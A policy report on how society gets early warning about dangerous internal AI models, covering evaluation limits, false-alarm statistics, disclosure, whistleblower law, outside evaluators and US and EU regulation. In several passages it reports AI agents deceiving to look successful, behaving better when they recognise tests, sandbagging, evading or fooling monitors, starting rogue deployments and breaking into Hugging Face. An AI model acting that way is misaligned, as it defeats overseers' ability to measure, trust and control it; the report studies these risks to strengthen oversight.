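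Long tests are slow and expensive. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. Current agents can complete versions that would take a person weeks. METR found them strongest on work like this, where it is easy to check whether they are making progress, and significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. Those weaker skills matter a great deal in a real attack, and they are harder to measure because a realistic test needs a capable opponent. A test of one agent also can't show what many can do together, as OpenAI found in July.

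Testers are also unlikely to find a problem they haven't thought to look for. In 2025, OpenAI's checks missed that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to agree with its users. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* suggested that outside experts might have spotted the problem.

### When the model distorts the result

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to complete the task or appear to have completed it. Such cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, and a company that reads only the scores can overestimate or underestimate what the model can do.

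A model that recognises a test may also behave better than it would in real use, which could explain part of the improvement that the British institute saw in newer Claude models. Suppose a model attacks in 20% of the sessions it classifies as real and 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure an attack rate of 4.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 20%), less than a quarter of the true rate of 20%. If the next version recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate will fall to about 2%, and the company may credit its safety training even though the attack rate in real use hasn't changed.

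More worryingly, a model might fail a test on purpose, perhaps because it expects a high score to bring restrictions. Researchers call this sandbagging. There is better evidence that models can hide behaviour than that they choose to. In the 2024 experiments with hidden triggers, the models concealed their behaviour because researchers had trained them to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, and the deception it saw was mostly aimed at looking successful. For now, a company is probably more likely to miss an ability because its test was weak than because the model concealed it. That could change as models improve, and successful concealment would leave little evidence.

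Companies can look for concealment by reading the reasoning that today's frontier models write out in ordinary language before they act. METR judged in early 2026 that this was likely to work. The best models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, and their design prevented them from working through a long chain of steps without it. The companies also told METR that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training might teach a model to write for its overseers while reaching its decisions some other way.

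Written reasoning can still mislead. A supervisor who read Mythos 5's motivated reasoning during the British test could have concluded, as the model did, that the targets were simulated. METR also tested the software that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to evade the monitors as the researcher did, because they can't plan anything difficult without writing it down.

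### Why most alarms can be false

A more sensitive test would miss less but would also raise more false alarms, which are a serious problem when the danger is rare. Suppose that 1 in 200 models has a dangerous ability, and that a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 20,000 models, 100 have the ability and 19,900 don't. The test flags 90 of the dangerous models and 995 of the harmless ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

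90 / (90 + 995) ≈ 8%

The test gives the right answer for 95% of all models, but about eleven in twelve of its alarms are false. Staff who have investigated ten false alarms may respond slowly to the next alarm. In June, OpenAI's staff let the hacking evaluation continue despite an alert.

A second test helps a lot if it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's.

| When the company raises an alarm | Dangerous models caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
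|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the model | 90 | 995 | 8% |
| Both tests flag it | 81 | about 50 | 62% |
| Either test flags it | 99 | about 1,940 | 5% |

Requiring both tests to agree makes an alarm far more credible, but the company then misses 19 dangerous models instead of 10. If it can investigate about 2,000 cases, it could act on either alarm and miss only one dangerous model.

Independent tests are hard to design. Two tests written by the same team, with similar instructions and the same software, tend to fail on the same models. If the second test repeats half of the first one's false alarms, agreement between them raises the share of alarms that are real to only 14%. A test designed by outsiders therefore adds more evidence than another test from the same company. It also takes time, and if confirming an alarm takes three weeks, people who are told only after confirmation lose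 three weeks of warning.

The starting figure of 1 in 200 matters as much as the accuracy of the test. If 1 model in 5 had the ability, a single alarm from the same test would be right 82% of the time. Several leading models were already highly skilled at hacking by spring 2026, so a company would be foolish to assume that a hacking alarm about its newest model was probably false. For a danger that no model has yet shown, the low figure is more reasonable and a single alarm deserves more doubt, although nobody knows the right figure for a new kind of ability.

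### Who outside the company can see what

People outside the company have to work with much less. Each group sees a different part of the picture.

| Group | What they can see | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Internal models, test results and incidents | Confidentiality agreements, fear for their jobs, and restricted access within the company |
| Government testers | Some unreleased models, often with fewer safeguards | Agreements with the developers, short test periods, and secrecy about results |
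| Outside researchers | Released models and published documents | Little access to training methods or internal models unless a company invites them |
| Journalists | Leaks, interviews and public records | No way to test a private model themselves |

Readers of press reports about Mythos Preview in March and other unreleased models in November learned that powerful models existed, but not how to protect a particular system.

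Government testers can do more if they are free to report what they find. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), a White House office recently asked officials at the US government's AI testing centre to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Reporting directly to the White House could get a warning to senior officials faster, but it could also make an unwelcome result easier to suppress.

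Lawmakers face what *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) calls an evidence dilemma. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, society may go unprotected. California's law is partly an attempt to gather that proof. It relies on companies to manage and disclose their own risks, and gives public bodies some power to check. *Trust but Verify* argues that the state still needs better testing capacity and enough information about serious incidents. Of three frontier AI bills now before Congress, only the SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally. But most of the Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

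Much of the secrecy comes from competition. Companies withhold information that rivals want, and defenders often need the same information. For example, Anthropic cut evidence from METR's study of its research. Stix and colleagues described internal systems as the ones outside researchers understand least.

### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has the best measurements of openness. The researchers scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how each one built, tested and distributed its flagship model. The average score was about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and the researchers suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but see little to gain from a high one.

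Companies were more open about what their models could do than about what might go wrong.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Capability tests, published at release | 12 |
| Risk tests, carried out before release and published with it | 4 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Enough code and instructions to repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with its tests | 0 |

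Wan and colleagues explain the difference between capability tests and risk tests by noting that a good capability score helps sell a model, while a published risk could help someone sue the company. The missing information on overlap between training data and test questions also makes capability scores less reliable, because a model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the skill.

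The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the fall is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues replaced or changed all but 9 of the 100 indicators, made some of them stricter, and scored several secretive companies for the first time. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also urged caution about the comparison. The drop in the number of companies that agreed to submit a report, from 14 to 7 for the 2025 index, is a clearer sign of decline. The researchers had to collect public information on the other 6 themselves.

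The index covers models that companies had already released. If only four of 13 published risk tests for a product on sale, outsiders can expect to learn even less about unreleased models.

Incident databases are much less likely to include a failure inside a company than one in public, because nobody outside the company sees it happen. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). The rise reflects wider use of AI and perhaps better reporting.

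### Staff who speak up

Employees are often the only people who know about a private capability and have no commercial reason to hide it, but they can lose a lot by speaking out. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

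Ordinary American whistleblower laws give little help to AI company employees who warn of danger. Most protect people who report that an employer has broken the law, but building a dangerous model may be legal. The federal law that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific" danger covers only government employees. Sayidali and colleagues take OpenAI's July incident as an example. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the break-in and told a government body.

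State law fills some of the gap. California protects staff who warn of a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who discovers a new hacking ability in a model may not know whether it could do that much harm. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed which employees the law protects. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal and invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal conduct (Mondaq, *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*).

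A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security weakness or a failure to deal with a serious danger, even if they are wrong. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley and Senator Chris Coons have also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

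Even a strong law would leave some problems. Legal protection often means compensation after a long dispute, and by then the employee may have lost a job and a career in a small industry. In January OpenAI fired a safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, so officials need enough access to check a claim before they alarm the public. And an employee can report only what they have seen, which may be very little if the company limits a new model to a small team.

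### METR's look inside four companies

A company can also invite outsiders to assess its internal models. The most ambitious assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored them.

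METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made such a deployment highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down. METR based these conclusions on whether the agents had the means to do harm, a motive to try, and an opportunity to succeed despite the company's safeguards. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months.

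The companies received a draft of the public report a week before publication as a courtesy, but they could not veto it. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, in which METR had to submit its evaluations for approval. The arrangement was also broader than METR's (2025) review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by two of its own models. In that review, METR assessed an argument that Anthropic had chosen.

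The other terms favoured the companies. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the private information METR wanted to use. Companies could also remove or anonymise private details about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. METR found that, with a few exceptions noted in the report, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions.

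Companies' right to withdraw quietly could bias the results. Suppose five companies had taken part and the one with the worst monitoring had withdrawn halfway through. Readers would have seen a report on four reasonably careful companies and had no reason to suspect a fifth. There is no sign that this happened, but under these terms readers could not tell if it had.

METR needs good relationships with companies to do this work, and it acknowledges that this influenced its judgement. It was slow to challenge redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor important to the main assessment. Dropping weak claims is good practice anyway. But because a company can refuse to take part next time, it has some influence over an evaluator even when it has no right to edit the report.

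The report also came out too late to serve as an early warning. METR published it on 19 May, 64 days after the assessment period ended, and by then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5. METR could have warned the companies privately much sooner, but a hospital or bank that waited for the public version would have received information about two months out of date.

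### Whether companies can be trusted to report their own problems

Most of what the public knows about dangerous private models comes from the companies that built them. Anthropic, for example, voluntarily announced Mythos Preview's hacking skills. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents from their own testing. Companies have the best access to their models and the most staff who understand them. A company that hides a danger also risks lawsuits and lost customers if the truth comes out. No outside body could currently replace the companies' testing and disclosure.

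Self-reporting still has a serious weakness as a source of warning because the company chooses when to report. Transformer reported in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a system card. Peter Wildeford, then at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, complained that AI companies "both do the homework and grade the homework". He wanted them to announce an important capability when they notice it, so that others have more time to prepare. A defender who takes 90 days to respond may need the report three months before the product is released, however frank and detailed it is.

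A company also can't report what it hasn't noticed, as OpenAI's slowness to detect the July break-in showed. Anthropic's search of its own transcripts is more encouraging, because it found no new serious incidents and should have found some if staff had been missing many. But Anthropic used Claude for the search, so it could again have missed any type of misconduct that Claude tends to overlook. A search by outsiders using a different model would be a much better check.

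## Why is it hard to intervene even when there is a warning?

People who receive a warning may not act on it, even when they have the power to stop the work. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert 14 days before agents broke into Hugging Face, but staff let the evaluation continue. Outsiders who receive a warning can't stop the work themselves, so they have to persuade the company or find a law that applies, and by then the technology may be hard to change.

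### Why knowledge tends to come too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised on untarred roads.

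AI systems developed in private quickly become hard to change. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so withdrawing it would disrupt most of the company's work. Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them.

The developer of a private model may understand it quite well, although Collingridge assumed that nobody understands a young technology. By early April, Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview could attack every major operating system, and its managers could have switched the model off. Most outsiders did not know about this capability and had no control over the model. Outsiders can therefore miss the period when a technology is still easy to change.

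This makes the problem easier in one respect, because passing on what a company already knows is simpler than predicting the future. It doesn't help when the company's own tests have missed a capability. For such cases, Collingridge advised keeping decisions reversible. For example, a company could make sure that its engineers can still run essential systems without the AI.

### Why law falls behind

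Laws also take time to write and to come into force. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which covers developers of frontier models, in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed amendments on 27 March 2026 and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. If METR's time horizon keeps growing tenfold a year, models will by then handle tasks about ten times as long as when she first signed the act. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, but its audits start in January 2028. On the same trend, the time horizon would grow about thirtyfold over those 18 months.

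A law that is slow to change can still be useful if it is general enough. For example, a duty to report serious incidents could last for years, but a rule requiring one particular hacking test would soon be out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

Even general laws contain thresholds that can become outdated. The California and New York laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Stix and colleagues assumed, then two years from now a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models with a ninth of the computing power, and neither law would cover the new model.

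### Whom to warn

Someone who learns of a dangerous capability can warn everyone, which may alert attackers, or warn a few defenders, which leaves everyone else exposed. The better choice depends on how much a public warning would help attackers and how much of the possible harm those few defenders could prevent.

Suppose an AI company finds a flaw that affects 1,000 organisations. Their repair times are spread evenly between 0 and 100 days, and attackers will find the flaw by themselves on day 120. If the company quietly tells the 100 largest organisations, they will all finish their repairs in time. The other 900 will learn of the flaw when the attacks begin and stay exposed for an average of 50 days each, or 45,000 organisation-days in total.

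If the company tells everyone and this helps attackers to start on day *a*, the share of organisations still exposed is (100 − *a*)/100, and they need another (100 − *a*)/2 days on average. With 1,000 organisations, that makes

total exposure = 5 × (100 − *a*)² organisation-days

If attackers need 40 days, the total is 18,000, much less than under the quiet warning. The public warning is better in this example unless attackers are ready within about five days.

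A quiet warning makes most sense when a few heavily connected organisations, such as cloud providers, account for much of the danger. For example, if an attack on one of the 100 largest organisations does as much damage as attacks on nine small ones, a public warning is worse than a quiet one when attackers are ready within 29 days. That speed is plausible now that AI can quickly turn a published fix into an attack.

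Warnings are also hard to keep secret. If each organisation that receives a warning has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 40% with 50 organisations and 99% with 500. Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, and intruders still gained access on the first day. Choosing a few recipients also leaves out others with good reason to want the information, including most euro-area banks.

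A company or government can instead announce that a danger exists without giving details, as the NSA did with cryptography in December. This works best when the remedy is the same whatever the details are. An organisation that hears only that an unnamed program has a serious flaw can put its staff on alert, but it can't install a fix. Attackers also learn from the announcement that they are likely to find a flaw if they search for one.

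### Why companies hesitate to stop alone

A company that finds a danger in its own model could stop work on it, but rivals might soon reach the same capability. Suppose the leader would reach it on day 100 and its rivals on days 110 and 130. If only the leader stops, the capability arrives just 10 days later. The leader alone bears the losses from stopping, and the delay is too short for a defender who needs 90 days to prepare.

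If AI research is automated, companies could lose more by stopping. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the company furthest ahead is best able to pull further ahead. Kwon and Casper add that competition weakens security, because precautions such as isolated computers and supplier checks cost money and slow the work.

A simple game shows why two companies might both continue even if both would prefer to stop. Suppose a company that continues gains 6 points but creates a risk that takes 4 points from each company. The table shows one company's result.

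| | Rival stops | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 0 | −4 |
| Company continues | 2 | −2 |

The company is 2 points better off if it continues, whatever its rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both continue and each ends up with −2, although each would have had 0 if both had stopped. A company can therefore sincerely call for a joint halt while refusing to go first. A rule binding both companies would solve the problem.

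This reasoning is much weaker when the danger comes from a company's own conduct. Rivals' progress did not make it inevitable that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face. If four companies each have a 5% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 18.5%. If one company stops, that chance falls to 14.3%, a reduction of almost a quarter, even though the other three continue.

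If the leading developer is far ahead, stopping also helps even when no one else stops, because a six-month lead gives defenders six months before rivals catch up. Stopping slows rivals directly if they rely on the leader's model outputs for training or on research stolen from it. Companies can resist competitive pressure, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some of their work in 2026.

The incentives also change if a company has to pay for more of the harm it causes. If each company lost 7 points to the risk in the game instead of 4, stopping would be the better choice whatever the rival did. State fines are too small to change the incentives much. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At customer prices, $1 million buys one day of AI use for about 417 researchers using it at OpenAI's median rate.

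### What the law requires in December 2026

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already apply to frontier developers, and New York's law will follow in January. The EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act, is voluntary.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models |
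| Covers internal use? | Yes | Yes | Probably, but untested |
| Regular reports | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The same | A safety framework, plus a detailed report when a model goes on the market |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
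| Power to order a halt | None | None | The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market |

Both states also require a company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

#### California and New York

The regular summaries come from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) confirms that California's law keeps them confidential. Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a requirement to publish assessments of internal models.

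A summary every three months can easily miss a model while it is private. Mythos Preview was in general internal use for only 42 days before it was announced, so the whole period could have fallen between two reports. California also lets a company set a different reasonable schedule, while New York's regulator has to agree to any change.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which matches California's law on this point, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which both states define using the same thresholds of casualties and damage. The attack on Hugging Face fell far below those thresholds.

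That attack might still qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But the clause excludes tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and the deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about OpenAI's hacking evaluation.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, two days after its alarm on 19 July. Even if California's 15-day deadline applied, it would not have run out until 3 August. The deadlines matter more for companies that would otherwise stay silent. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in Hindustan Times, reported that AI companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

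Illinois goes further than either state. It is the first to require a yearly independent audit of whether large developers comply, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

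#### The European Union

The AI Act applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this exemption covers a model that helps a company develop commercial products.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models mention only models placed on the market, but under an explanatory passage, a model also counts as being on the market if a company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that this would cover most internal models used for real work. A company whose staff use a model only in California could still argue that it hasn't put anything into service in the EU.

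Companies that have signed the Code must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Unlike the American state laws, the Code covers a serious breach even if nobody is hurt.

### How an internal model can escape oversight

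Kwon and Casper reviewed these laws in January 2026 and found that even those that mention internal use leave important terms undefined. Large developers in California and New York must describe how they review a model's risks before using it "extensively" inside the company. Neither law specifies whether "extensively" refers to how many people use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on its work.

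Internal models also change continuously, while the laws mostly require checks at fixed points. A company might assess a model in January and then adjust it every day. If each adjustment improves the model by 1%, it is 82% better after 60 days (1.01⁶⁰ ≈ 1.82), even though no single change looks important. Under both state laws and the EU's Code, the company largely decides which changes are big enough to report.

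Regulators also have little way of checking the information companies give them. California and New York require summaries, but not the underlying test results. In some cases, a regulator can demand more information only from a company it knows the law covers, but it needs that same information to find out whether the law covers the company. New York's law partly solves this by making large developers register, though the register won't list their internal models. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, have inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

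Stix and colleagues were more optimistic about existing law. In 2025 they examined over 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover more than public release, and some explicitly included internal use. If courts accepted that reading, many duties would already apply to private models.

The newer American laws leave less room for this interpretation. California and New York both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company must publish a report on a model only when it releases that model. Separate clauses cover internal use. In the EU, the words "own use" support the broader reading, and Kwon and Casper rely on an Apollo analysis to make the same point. The two teams therefore disagree less than they seem to. The main weakness in the state laws is that regulators learn too little about internal use and can't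 verify what they are told.

### Who could order a halt

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives anyone the power to order a company to stop using a dangerous model. The nearest thing is a New York rule that bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current registration, with a penalty of $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. A court could impose limits under older laws, and the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* seeks such limits on OpenAI.

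The EU has stronger powers. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But restriction and withdrawal concern a model's availability on the market, so it is unclear whether the Commission could stop a company from using a model it has never offered to anyone.

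A bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would fill this gap. Under the version introduced in July 2026, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewing an order would require new findings. The largest developers would have to hire independent verifiers, who would report an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours.

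The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt. But it would let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations and not lower it, even though better algorithms may make a lower threshold necessary.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. Any bill that hasn't passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, including the House's *AI Incident Reporting Act*, which would require some developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce.

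Much of the argument in Washington is about pre-emption, or replacing state laws with federal ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan's November outline would let stricter state laws stand. No federal statute overrides the state laws yet, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed policy statement aimed at those laws.

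Federal pressure can help stop a state AI bill even without a federal statute. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports that passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, has since criticised a proposed three-year freeze on state AI laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

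International agreements are weaker still. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

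### The case against mandatory reporting

The most common objection is cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argues that differing state rules weigh most on small businesses. This is a fair complaint about AI laws in general, but the regular reports on internal use apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, and most of the savings are extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore little help in judging what a few large companies would spend on quarterly summaries.

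Leaks are a more serious worry. An office that holds reports on several companies' unreleased models would be an attractive target for spies. New York limits access to authorised staff and exempts the reports from its public-records law. Asking for summaries also limits what a thief could learn, but it leaves officials with less to check. Kwon and Casper accept that companies have legitimate secrets, but cite banking, nuclear power and medicine as industries where regulators manage to inspect sensitive information.

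Reporting also gives the government more power. An agency that hears early about a new hacking ability might keep it for its own use, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. An administration with the power to halt a model could threaten a company it disliked. The FRONTIER Act would limit this by requiring written reasons for every order, sending each one to Congress and letting companies challenge them in court. But the bill, like the laws in California and New York, excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

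## What could give society more warning and limit the damage?

AI companies have adopted most of the current measures voluntarily and could withdraw them, because the law requires little of them so far. Measures can reduce harm by giving people earlier warning of a dangerous capability, delaying its arrival, or helping defenders respond faster. If defenders are still exposed, backups and barriers between systems can keep a failure from spreading.

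### Checking a model before staff use it

Stix and colleagues recommended in 2025 that companies test each advanced model for scheming before employees start using it, limit access to people who need it, and set up a board and a team to supervise internal use. They also recommended that companies write a system card at that stage and share it with the relevant government agencies. Officials would then know about a model weeks or months before the public did, and could draw up emergency plans with the company. In return, governments could help companies with energy supplies and security.

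Anthropic's 24-hour review and OpenAI's reviews before internal deployment follow part of this advice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for checks to start earlier, during training. A company would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those, because each new level of capability brings new complications.

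Early reports can also omit the danger. A system card for Mythos Preview published on 24 February could have given officials 42 days' notice before the public announcement, but it would probably have left out the model's hacking skill and might only have reassured them. For the card to be useful, the company would have had to update it as soon as testers found something new.

Government testers need time to test a model as well as documents about it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how early access to one of the company's agents helped American testers understand the system. They later found two new security flaws in the released version.

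### Evaluators inside the companies

A government that receives a system card still depends on the company's account of its own model. Outsiders who work inside the company can check that account. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started work at Anthropic with "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

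METR is the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

A month later, OpenAI announced four assessors with narrower jobs. METR is looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published more of their terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

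| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own controls | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Length | Not announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved employees; others on request | Approved employees |
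| What the company can remove from a report | Narrow categories, such as customer data and some details of model design | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Results on internal-only models | METR can publish them | Apollo plans to report on internal deployment | Transluce can't publish them |

All three can tell readers when redactions affect their conclusions. METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction at Anthropic was justified.

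Transluce's restriction matters most for early warning, because the public can't test internal-only models. Its complete findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on a danger, but Transluce could not warn the public about it. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted by thezvi. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

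In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements, for which no standards exist yet. thezvi's more serious complaint is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

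Outside evaluators have made useful findings even with limited access. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system in a pilot over the summer. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this, and the public received only a summary. METR's study of Anthropic also gave outsiders their best evidence that AI research was speeding up.

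But six people can't examine everything a large AI company does. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks, which Anthropic itself uses as a comparison, have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. Evaluators may also publish too late to give an early warning, as METR did with its report on four companies. They could give much more warning if they alerted a government body on the day they found a danger and finished the report afterwards.

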